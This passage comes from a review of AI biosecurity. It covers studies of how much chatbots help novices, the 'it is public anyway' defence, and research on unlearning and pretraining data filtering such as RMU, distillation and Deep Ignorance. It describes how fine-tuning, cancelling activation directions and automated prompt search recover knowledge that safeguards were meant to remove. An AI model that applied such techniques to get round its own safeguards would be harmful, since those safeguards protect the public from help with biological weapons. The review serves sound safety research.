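The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory training. They have the manual skills that novices lack, and they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. They might therefore gain more from the same model, or they might gain less because they already know most of what it can tell them. In tests that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 on written protocols when they had a model and 0.37 when they had only the internet, although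 flaws kept even the best plans from being fully workable. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes two earlier studies of written plans that found less benefit. In a test by OpenAI with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a slight, non-significant benefit, and an exercise by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans.

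The study's conditions differed from those a novice attacker would face. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But an attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, study at home and ask other people for help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

Developers have acted without waiting for a trial to find a large effect. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. METR supports acting early, since classifiers probably take months to build and a developer that started only after an alarming result would be too late.

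### "It is public anyway"

When chatbots are reported to have given dangerous answers, their developers often say the information was already public. In April 2026 the New York Times reported that chatbots had given biosecurity experts detailed advice on obtaining, modifying and releasing pathogens. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

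The first half of that response is probably true of most answers, since models learn largely from public text, but the second half does not follow from it. Someone searching the internet still has to know what to look for, tell good sources from bad and combine what they find. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Times that one chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". A search engine is much less likely to do that for a beginner.

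Relman's experience also does not show whether a chatbot would help a novice, because he could judge which of its suggestions made sense, whereas a novice might follow the bad ones. The two novice studies are better evidence because they compared chatbot users with people who had only the internet. Chatbots helped much more than the internet alone on computer-based tasks, and perhaps a little more in the laboratory. It is therefore reasonable to guess that mid-2025 models added little to public information in laboratory work, but "it is public anyway" does not hold as a general argument.

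### The Las Vegas explosion

The same argument came up after an actual attack. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the vehicle exploded. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. Fortune (2025) reported that he had looked for information about explosive targets and ammunition and asked whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

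The local sheriff called the use of AI a "game changer". International Business Times' *Cybertruck Attack On Trump Hotel Was Planned Using ChatGPT* reports that he also said it was the first US case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. In a statement quoted in a news report on the AI Incident Database, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given information already available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities.

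These accounts are compatible, but neither shows how much ChatGPT helped. A commentary in Fortune (2025) pointed out that the public knew what Livelsberger had asked but not what ChatGPT had answered. It accepted that he could have found the information elsewhere, but argued that a chatbot makes it easier to find. That may be true, but nobody can say what he would have done with a search engine instead. He was also a Green Beret who had served twice in Afghanistan, so he may have known more about explosives than a novice.

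According to OpenAI, ChatGPT answered him, so he did not need to get around a refusal. Better refusal training might not have changed that, because any tourist might ask whether fireworks are legal in Arizona, and a chatbot that refused to answer such questions would be much less useful.

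## Trying to remove knowledge from a trained model

Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model so that a jailbreak can do little harm. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method for unlearning hazardous knowledge, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), along with WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark that most later work has used to test such methods. Within months, other researchers had shown that most of the knowledge was still in the models after unlearning.

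### A test that gives nothing away

Researchers need a public test to compare unlearning methods, but a public list of questions and answers about making weapons would help attackers. WMDP's questions therefore cover only proxy knowledge, meaning precursors, neighbours or components of the dangerous knowledge. A proxy test for the secret source of Arqous, the invented spice, might include questions about how cooks extract flavour from plant stalks, but never about which plant Arqous comes from.

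Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. They started from threat models, which describe the stages of an attack, and wrote questions that might come up during those stages. They focused on offensive knowledge because losing knowledge of laboratory safety would make a model less useful to honest people. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality. Experts also removed any question they thought sensitive. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitivity, and lawyers checked the set against US export controls.

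A low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but a high score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. To test the proxy, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. One model scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that the effect of unlearning extends to somewhat more dangerous facts, but the withheld questions were also multiple-choice and came from the same project.

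### How RMU works

RMU trains one copy of the model while a second copy stays frozen for comparison. It needs a forget set of texts about the hazardous subject and a retain set of harmless texts. Training minimises

L = E_forget ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖²

Here h_new(t) and h_old(t) are the activations for token t at one chosen layer, in the trained copy and the frozen copy respectively. E is the average over the tokens of each set. The vector u points in a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, c sets its length, and α is the weight of the second term.

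The first term pushes the activations for every token of a hazardous text towards the same meaningless vector, c·u. In the experiments, large activations in an early layer made it hard for later layers to process the text. The second term penalises changes to the activations for harmless text. If the forget set described how to make Arqous, the trained model's later layers would receive noise whenever a text mentioned the spice, but a soup recipe would produce nearly the same activations as before.

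Training changes only three layers, which saves memory. The biology forget set contained the research papers behind the benchmark questions, and the cybersecurity forget set contained selected documents from the code-sharing site GitHub. Neither set included the questions themselves. The retain set came from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

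The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU for three open models. MMLU is an exam covering 57 subjects. Guessing would score 25% on all three tests.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

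None of the three older methods in the comparison came close. The one that reduced Zephyr's biology score the most left it at 43.8% and lowered its MMLU score by seven points. RMU's average loss on MMLU was small, but the models did much worse on the virology and computer security questions, though they kept their college biology. RMU had therefore removed harmless knowledge close to the target. A retain set of general Wikipedia articles gives the method little information about how to separate hazardous virology from ordinary virology.

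Li and colleagues also looked for hidden knowledge. Linear probes trained to pick out the right answer did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for adversarial text, tested on one prompt from each subject, got the original Yi-34B to answer in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. The researchers suspected that a method changing three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They did not claim that RMU could withstand fine-tuning, since they had designed it for hosted models.

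### Hidden or gone

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave an exact definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, θ the model's parameters after pretraining, and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Imagine a second world in which Arqous comes from fennel, and train and unlearn a model in each world. If unlearning has removed the fact, nobody can tell from the parameters which model came from which world. A model that has merely stopped mentioning celery fails this standard, because its parameters still differ from those of the fennel model.

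Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They took sets of facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Retraining can't teach the model the remaining facts, so if it answers questions about them correctly, it must still have had the information. The result is a recovery rate:

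recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods, including RMU. For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Even when RMU was applied much more strongly, reducing accuracy on other material to 25%, retraining brought back much of the unlearned knowledge.

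The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model that knew nothing would still guess a quarter of the answers correctly. If the original model scored 60%, an 88% recovery rate would mean a score of about 53%, which would retain 79% of the original's lead over guessing.

The test gave a different result for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning, with recovery rates below 35% for two of the three methods. Many unlearning studies use invented facts taught this way because researchers can be sure the model did not already know them. Such studies may overstate how thoroughly a method removes knowledge learned in pretraining, where a model gets its hazardous knowledge.

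A high recovery rate is strong evidence that the information survived, but a low one doesn't prove that it was removed, since a method might hide each fact in a different way. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which can't easily be split into independent facts.

### Unlearning compared with refusal

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, asked whether unlearning differs much from refusal training. They compared two unlearning methods, RMU and negative preference optimisation (NPO), with ordinary refusal training on the same hazardous subjects, using Zephyr-7B. They gave themselves full access to the model's parameters and activations, more than RMU's designers had assumed an attacker would have. The table shows scores on the WMDP biology questions, where the unprotected model scored 64.4%. The researchers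 counted the most probable of the four options as the answer, so a model could not lower its score by refusing.

| Protection | Before any attack | Best attack that left the weights unchanged | Brief training on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 64.7% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 46.0% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 50.7% | 57.0% |

The unrelated text could not have taught the model the answers, so they must have been in the parameters already. Longer training of the same kind restored the full score under all three protections. RMU depended on particular directions in the activations, much as refusal does in the experiments by Arditi and colleagues, and cancelling those directions undid it completely. RMU hid the answers better from attempts to read them directly from the activations, so a researcher who relied on that check would have overrated it. NPO was the most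 robust, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score by six points.

### Identical answers from different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that training a model to behave like one that never had the unwanted knowledge isn't enough to remove it. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model on the English text alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's predictions in both languages, until the two models' predictions hardly differed. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. An experiment with arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the unwanted skills, gave the same result.

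The researchers also trained a new model, starting from random parameters, to imitate the English-only model. It produced the same predictions as the other two, but it learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen any. Testing the two imitators' answers can't distinguish them, because the difference is the knowledge left over in the earlier one's parameters.

This suggested a remedy that uses distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's probabilities. A developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method and then distils the result into a model with random parameters. The student learns only from the teacher's predictions, so it mostly doesn't pick up knowledge that the teacher has but does not show. In the tests, students relearned the unwanted material much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained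 on filtered data. If the teacher still shows some of the unwanted skill after unlearning, the student can learn it.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old model the noise replaces. The model is unchanged when α is 0 and completely random when α and β are both 1. Distillation then restores the wanted abilities. A larger α makes the unlearning harder to reverse, but distillation takes longer.

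At its strongest setting, this method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computing power. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas a filter has to classify all of it. The saving in computing power is modest. If it carried over to the largest Olmo 3 model, whose base training took about 47 days, the method would take 28 to 38 days. Companies often distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones anyway, so unlearning first would add little expense for them.

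Those figures come from the language and arithmetic experiments with small models. On WMDP, the team tested a milder version of the method on Gemma-2-2B. This version slowed relearning, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and rival methods achieved a similar balance of robustness and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training, since they distilled on an amount of text equal to 0.015% of the original corpus. That is plausible, but this experiment doesn't show how well the full method would remove hazardous biology knowledge from a large model.

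### Progress since then

Researchers have continued to report gains. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) compared 50 unlearning runs and found that fine-tuning mostly reversed the unlearning done after the model's general performance began to suffer, defined as a 0.1% rise in the loss on harmless text. Unlearning done before that point survived. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes an addition to existing methods that lowers accuracy after Deeb and Roger's test, even when the models compared had forgotten equally well beforehand. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), relearning from 60 samples raised an NPO model's score on the biology questions to 63%, compared with 36% for a model with the new protection.

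Sixty samples is a small attack, though, and safeguards tend to look stronger in developers' own tests than in outside ones. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), developers often report that a safeguard withstands fine-tuning on thousands of examples, while the best result under outside testing is resistance to several hundred training steps. Leading unlearning methods have repeatedly failed within dozens of steps. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known methods and found that none could prevent relearning once the attacker had tried enough learning rates, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the parameters.

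Robustness can also reduce a model's general ability. *SAUL* (2026) compared methods that had all lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP to near chance. The model scored 41.4% on MMLU after one method designed to resist relearning, and 53.5% after another method.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that even completely removing information before release can't guarantee slow recovery, because recovery also depends on how the model responds to further training. A model with no trace of the source of Arqous could still learn it quickly from a cookbook. Filtering the pretraining data slows relearning more than later unlearning does, as Glarou and Jaggi (2026) note in *DETER*, but neither prevents it.

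### What unlearning offers a hosted model

Most of these attacks require access to the weights or activations, which users of a hosted model don't have. If these users find a prompt that gets past an unlearned model's refusals, the model may still produce nonsense because it can't process the subject properly.

Prompts alone can sometimes recover knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Łucki and colleagues raised the RMU model's biology score to 53.9% by placing certain text before the questions, although they needed access to the model's internals to find that text. *REBEL* (2026) reports that, in a test with 100 biology questions, an automated search for prompts recovered some answers from unlearned models that had seemed close to guessing. A hosting company would therefore still need classifiers and monitoring, which might also detect such a search.

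A company that lets customers fine-tune its models has an advantage over one that publishes the weights, because it can apply unlearning again after the customer has finished. Full fine-tuning can undo the unlearning method in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), but adding the method's original weight changes back afterwards restores most of the effect, so the company does not have to repeat the whole unlearning process for every customer.

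Unlearning may not need to change the weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects the model's activations while it is running. This reduced Zephyr-7B's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5% and lowered its MMLU score by less than one point. Like a classifier, this method protects only a hosted model.

A developer that hosts its model can also limit the damage to legitimate work. Li and colleagues suggest giving most users the unlearned model and letting approved virologists and security professionals use the original. This raises the same problems of identity checks and stolen accounts as exempting researchers from classifiers.

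## Deep Ignorance: a model trained without dual-use biology texts

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge, and most methods leave it in the parameters, where fine-tuning can recover it. A developer can avoid this by removing the relevant texts before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach by training models from scratch with and without dual-use biology texts. The team came from the UK's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open language models.

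Filtering reduced the models' knowledge of dual-use biology, and fine-tuning restored it much more slowly than it does after unlearning. However, the filtered models could still use a dangerous text if someone put it in the prompt.

### A word list, then a classifier

The first stage of the filter is a blocklist of 6,178 scientific terms. To build it, the team had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B extract specialised terms from 15,231 of the research papers in WMDP's biology forget set. Llama then checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk, and the team also dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers. Documents containing at least two of the remaining terms go to the second stage, and the rest stay in the corpus.

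This word search takes little compute, and it cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents. It caught 98% of the labelled test documents that contained proxy knowledge, but it also flagged many harmless ones. The second stage is meant to correct those mistakes. It uses ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that classifies text. The team trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents. Because most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, the team had a language model rewrite many of them as articles, lectures and exams so that the classifier would recognise the same knowledge in other forms. The classifier reads a long document in chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above a threshold.

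Suppose a developer wants to keep a model from learning about Arqous, the invented spice, and the blocklist includes "Arqous" and "stalk extraction". A restaurant review that mentions only the spice stays in the training data. A business report on the Arqous trade and a paper on making it might each contain both terms, and the classifier should keep the report and remove the paper. But a botany paper that describes the stalk extraction and calls the product a celery concentrate contains only one listed term, so it also stays, because the classifier reviews only documents that the blocklist flags.

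### What the filters removed

The models trained in two phases. Pretraining covered 500 billion tokens of English web pages, and a final phase called annealing covered another 50 billion, with more scientific papers and worked questions. The team varied the filter between the phases:

| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: blocklist only | 8.42% | 9.36% |
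| Weak: blocklist only in pretraining, both stages in annealing | 8.42% | 4.96% |
| Extra weak: both stages throughout, with a higher threshold | 0.94% | 2.02% |

The strong filter removed about 35 million of the 410 million pretraining documents, most of them probably harmless. The extra weak filter, which removes a document only if the classifier gives some part of it at least a 50% chance of containing proxy knowledge, would have removed only about one in nine of those 35 million. The weak filter's threshold is just 1.05%, because the team preferred removing too much to missing something.

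A sample of the documents removed by the weak filter includes an article about oil prices during the Covid-19 pandemic, a Wikipedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a question from a programmers' forum about making software harder to reverse-engineer. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably have a high false-positive rate. They did not measure the filters' accuracy on the actual training data because labelling enough of it would have been too much work.

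To avoid losing too much science, the team replaced what the weak filter removed with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved. Filtered models trained on some text more than once, so that every model trained on a total of 550 billion tokens. As a precaution, the team did not publish the removed documents.

### What filtering cost

The team estimates the computation for training one model as

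C = 8.32 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (6.86 billion) and D is the number of training tokens (550 billion). This gives about 3.14 × 10²² operations. Building the two-stage filter and running it on all the data took 2.62 × 10²⁰, or 0.83% as much. For the weak filter, which needs the classifier only in annealing, the figure is 0.61%.

About 70% of the 0.83% went to preparing training examples and training the classifier, which a developer would have to do only once. The compute needed to run the classifier depends on the amount of text, while the compute needed to train the language model depends on the amount of text multiplied by the model's size. Filtering should therefore take a smaller share of the total for larger models.

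Relative to training, filtering took more machine time than its operation count suggests. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors, or roughly 2,900 processor-hours, which is about 18% of the 15,600 needed to train one model. The processors evidently performed far fewer operations per hour than in training, perhaps because the blocklist search doesn't run on them. Better engineering could probably reduce the filtering time, and a developer training several models on the same corpus would need to filter it only once.

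### Keeping test-taking tricks out of the score

The team measured proxy knowledge with WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. A model can get many of these right without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest of the four options, for example, scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. If filtered and unfiltered models both used such tricks, the gap between their scores would understate the gap in their knowledge.

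To find questions that could be answered without reading them, the team showed three other models only the answer options. The models scored between 50% and 55%. All three got the same 405 questions right, compared with about 20 expected from random guessing. The team dropped those 405 questions and kept the other 868, which it calls the robust set.

A second version of the test never shows the model the options together. For each possible answer a to a question q, the team calculated

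s(a) = (1/|a|) × Σₜ log p(aₜ | q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

where |a| is the length of the answer, and counted the answer with the highest score as the model's choice. Dividing by the length keeps long answers from losing just because they contain more tokens. The model can't compare the options or rule any out, so this version is harder. The team left out 197 questions that make sense only with the options in view, such as those with "all of the above", which left 1,076.

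A model's score could also understate its knowledge if filtering had removed so many biology quizzes that the format was unfamiliar. To test this, the team trained both the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions on other subjects. Both gained about two points on the robust set, and the gap between them stayed near ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap.

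### How much less the models knew

| Test (percentage correct) | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology proxy, robust multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Biology proxy, options not shown | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |
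| Average of the four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

When the options were not shown, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. When the options were shown, they scored nine or ten points above guessing, so filtering had removed only about half of the unfiltered model's lead. Some of the remaining lead may be test-taking skill that the robust set failed to exclude, and the models may also have used ordinary biology to rule out wrong answers. The strong filter did not reliably beat the weak one on either test, since differences of one or two points could be due to chance with this many questions.

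Filtering barely reduced general abilities. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. The weakly filtered model's higher average is poor evidence that filtering helps, because it comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, and the study reports two LAMBADA scores almost five points apart for what appears to be the same unfiltered model.

The filter's effect on harmless knowledge close to the target is harder to judge. When the team tested biology separately, it used only high-school and college questions. It left out virology and medical genetics, where a filter would do the most damage, because they overlap too much with WMDP. A model treated with the RMU unlearning method had kept its college biology but lost much of its virology.

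### Trying to teach the biology back

The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that earlier tests had found unusually resistant to tampering. Like RMU, circuit breaking disrupts a model's activations when it processes text on a dangerous subject, in this case by turning them until they are at right angles to what they were before:

cos(h_new(t), h_old(t)) = 0

For harmless text, training keeps h_new close to h_old. The researchers also gave some of the models latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations to bring out the unwanted knowledge while training the model not to show it.

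These safeguards and the filters were about equally effective before any tampering. Circuit breaking gave lower scores on multiple choice and was better against prompts that contained 16 solved examples. Filtering gave lower scores when the answer options were not shown and was better on average against text found by an automated search.

The larger difference appeared when the team fine-tuned the models on the WMDP forget set, which includes the papers behind the test questions. They trained each model for 10,000 steps, which covered the set twice, about 305 million tokens in all. Earlier comparable studies had stopped at 3,000 steps or fewer. The filtered models' scores rose but ended well below those of the original unfiltered model, according to lead author Kyle O'Brien's summary (2026). The team plots the recovery as curves but gives no final scores. They report that filtering outperformed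 existing post-training safeguards by more than a factor of ten.

Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text provides clearer evidence that filtering had kept the knowledge out. It quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. In tests by Łucki and colleagues, similar brief training had restored most of an RMU model's biology score. The filtered models apparently had little knowledge to recover, so an attacker would have to teach them the material.

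Learning new facts takes many examples. In the experiments with invented facts, the small model needed hundreds of exposures to learn each one, while the attack trained the model on the papers only twice. The attack also supplied less than 1% as much text as the strong filter had removed from the pretraining data, assuming the removed documents were of average length.

Filtering was the strongest defence in every tampering test except one. In that test, O'Brien and colleagues looked for changes to a model's activations that made it answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied those changes on the test questions. This worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on multiple choice, but failed when the options were not shown. They suspect that the changes improved the models' test-taking rather than uncovering hidden knowledge of biology.

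Fine-tuning raised the filtered model's scores, so co-author Stephen Casper overstates the result in the University of Oxford (2025) announcement when he says the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after attempts at further training. "Deep Ignorance" gives a more cautious account, saying that 300 million tokens of fine-tuning is not a large amount. The attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand.

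O'Brien and colleagues reply that good training data may be harder to get than computing power. They note that WMDP was expensive to make, and that hazardous material would take more expertise to assemble than their harmless stand-in. But much of that money paid experts to write and check benchmark questions that an attacker doesn't need. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has worked out how the effort of building such a dataset relates to its effect on a model.

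### Reading what training left out

A model trained without dual-use biology texts can still use the information in them if someone pastes it into the prompt. Deep Ignorance tests this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of 1,000 papers in the forget set. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial for one who had it. In the closed-book version the model sees only the question, and in the open-book version it also sees the abstract.

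The filtered models did well on the open-book version of the test. Filtering removes facts but leaves the ability to read, so a search tool can supply what the training data left out. But the test only required finding an answer in one short text, so it doesn't show whether a filtered model could combine many papers into a workable plan.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models helped. They then mostly failed the open-book questions, even though the prompt contained the answer, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of any text on the subject. The combination also resisted the prompts with solved examples and the disturbed activations better than either method alone. It probably also makes the model less useful to honest users, such as virologists, because it can't answer even an easy question about a virology abstract.

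No combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning followed by an open-book test. Fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking, and the filtered model can then use the information supplied in the test.

How much this matters depends on whether an attacker who already has the right papers gains anything from the model. In a footnote, Deep Ignorance (2025) argues that the benefit is probably limited because people can use a search tool themselves. O'Brien has since withdrawn that argument. By autumn 2026, AI agents were automating his experiments, and he found them an enormous help even though he can program. He writes that he had based his judgement too much on the chatbots of 2025. The study of computer-based biology tasks is also evidence against the footnote's argument, because language models helped novices much more than the internet alone did. Those models were trained without filtering out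 biology, though, so some of the benefit may have come from what they learned in training.

The same weakness can be an advantage for a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of dual-use biology only for users the company trusts. The company would not need a second model for experts, but it would still have to check who they are.

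### False biology and toxic text

The team also tried to fill the gap in the models' knowledge with falsehoods. It had Claude rewrite the forget set in two ways, one with subtle errors that only an expert would notice and one scrambled almost to nonsense, and mixed the false papers into the annealing data. This slightly slowed relearning on multiple choice but often raised the models' scores on other tests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better, and that thousands of unrelated errors did not form a coherent false belief.

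Filtering seems to work better for some kinds of harm than for others. *Deep Ignorance* also tested attacks on two small models from *Safety Pretraining*, one of them trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. The researchers suggest that filtering can keep a model from learning a technical fact because such facts are precise and appear in relatively few documents. Rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime takes no special knowledge, so a model can pick it up from a few examples. This hypothesis is based on a few small models, but it fits both results. A developer who filters out dual-use biology would therefore still need refusal training.

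### Would it work for a frontier model?

The models in the study were weak even for their size. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the WMDP biology questions. It scored 52.8% on the full set, compared with 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. None of the models had assistant training. They had little dangerous knowledge to begin with, which may have made it easier to keep that knowledge out.

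A filter is also likely to miss more documents in a larger corpus. Suppose a fact appears in 10,000 documents and the filter catches 98% of them. The 200 that remain might be too few for a small model to learn the fact reliably. Pretraining for Olmo 3 covered about ten times as much text as this study. If ten times as many documents stated the fact, the same catch rate would leave 2,000, which would probably be enough. The missed documents may also have something in common. This study's classifier was trained only on English text, for instance, so it may be much worse at recognising the same knowledge in other languages.

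However, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study of language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models than in smaller ones. That is encouraging, but those models were even smaller than the ones in *Deep Ignorance*.

A more capable model might also infer what the filter removed. A reader of O'Brien's posts on the forum LessWrong objects that a model could reconstruct dangerous knowledge from general science, using the same reasoning that makes it useful elsewhere. GPT-3.5 made a simple inference of this kind when it identified Paris from a list of distances. The tests in *Deep Ignorance* cover known facts and do not measure this ability. The filtered models' remaining lead on multiple choice might come in small part from such inference.

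Filtering has worked less well in biological foundation models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning and probing may still recover the missing capabilities. Even without fine-tuning, a simple probe of Evo 2's activations could predict the effects of mutations and a virus's virulence about as well as a model trained without filtering. This is probably because the excluded viruses have much in common with the sequences that remained, so the model could generalise to them. Most of the facts in a virology paper are harder to infer from the rest of the web, but inferring them may become easier as language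 models improve.

The study also covers only biology, where much of the relevant knowledge is in a recognisable scientific literature. Hacking overlaps more with ordinary programming, which developers want their models to learn. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* describes an attempt to separate the two in a far larger model. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters, and said it had removed cyber-related data from pretraining and reinforcement learning. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, but still did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures, but if they are accurate, the filtered model kept most of its hacking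 ability.

O'Brien and colleagues note that several frontier companies say they filter harmful content from their pretraining data, but none gives precise details of what it removed or how well the filtering worked. O'Brien writes that an Anthropic experiment led to broadly the same conclusion as his own work, but that negative results from OpenAI are hard to reconcile with either.

EleutherAI has released 18 of the study's models for outsiders to examine, many with versions from different points in training. *Bergson* (2026) used the strongly filtered model to trace which words it learns proxy knowledge from. The researchers fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, most of them from the forget set, and estimated how much each token had contributed to the biology score. Repeating the training without the most influential 10% of tokens raised the model's loss on the test questions by 0.062, compared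 with 0.003 when a random 10% was removed. The model apparently learns much of this knowledge from a small part of each text, so a more precise filter might not have to discard whole documents.

O'Brien now thinks his paper may have painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering. He thinks filtering prevents a model from learning the material but is not enough to protect open-weight models, because an attacker can fine-tune the model on relevant data or put the filtered material in the prompt. A robust safeguard would also have to stop the model from reasoning about such material, which he expects to require new science rather than scaling up known techniques.

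## Other ways to keep knowledge out during training

O'Brien and colleagues' filter removes whole documents, and the model then trains normally on the rest. Some other researchers remove individual words instead, and some use the removed documents to train the model against the subject. Most of these experiments use medicine or ordinary biology as a stand-in for weapons knowledge, because the models are too small to learn much that is dangerous.

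### Anthropic's filter for weapons text

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment in filtering CBRN text out of pretraining data. A classifier scored each document for harmfulness, and the filter removed those that scored above a threshold. The team then trained pairs of models from scratch, with one model in each pair trained on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents.

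The team had several kinds of classifier to choose from:

| Classifier | Basis for its score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | A small language model trained on labelled harmful and harmless text, like Claude's first safety classifiers |
| Prompted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written list of forbidden content |
| Holdout loss | Whether a model exposed to harmful CBRN text predicts the document much better than an ordinary model does |
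| FastText | The words and word pairs in the document |
| Name matching | How densely the document mentions names from a list of CBRN terms |

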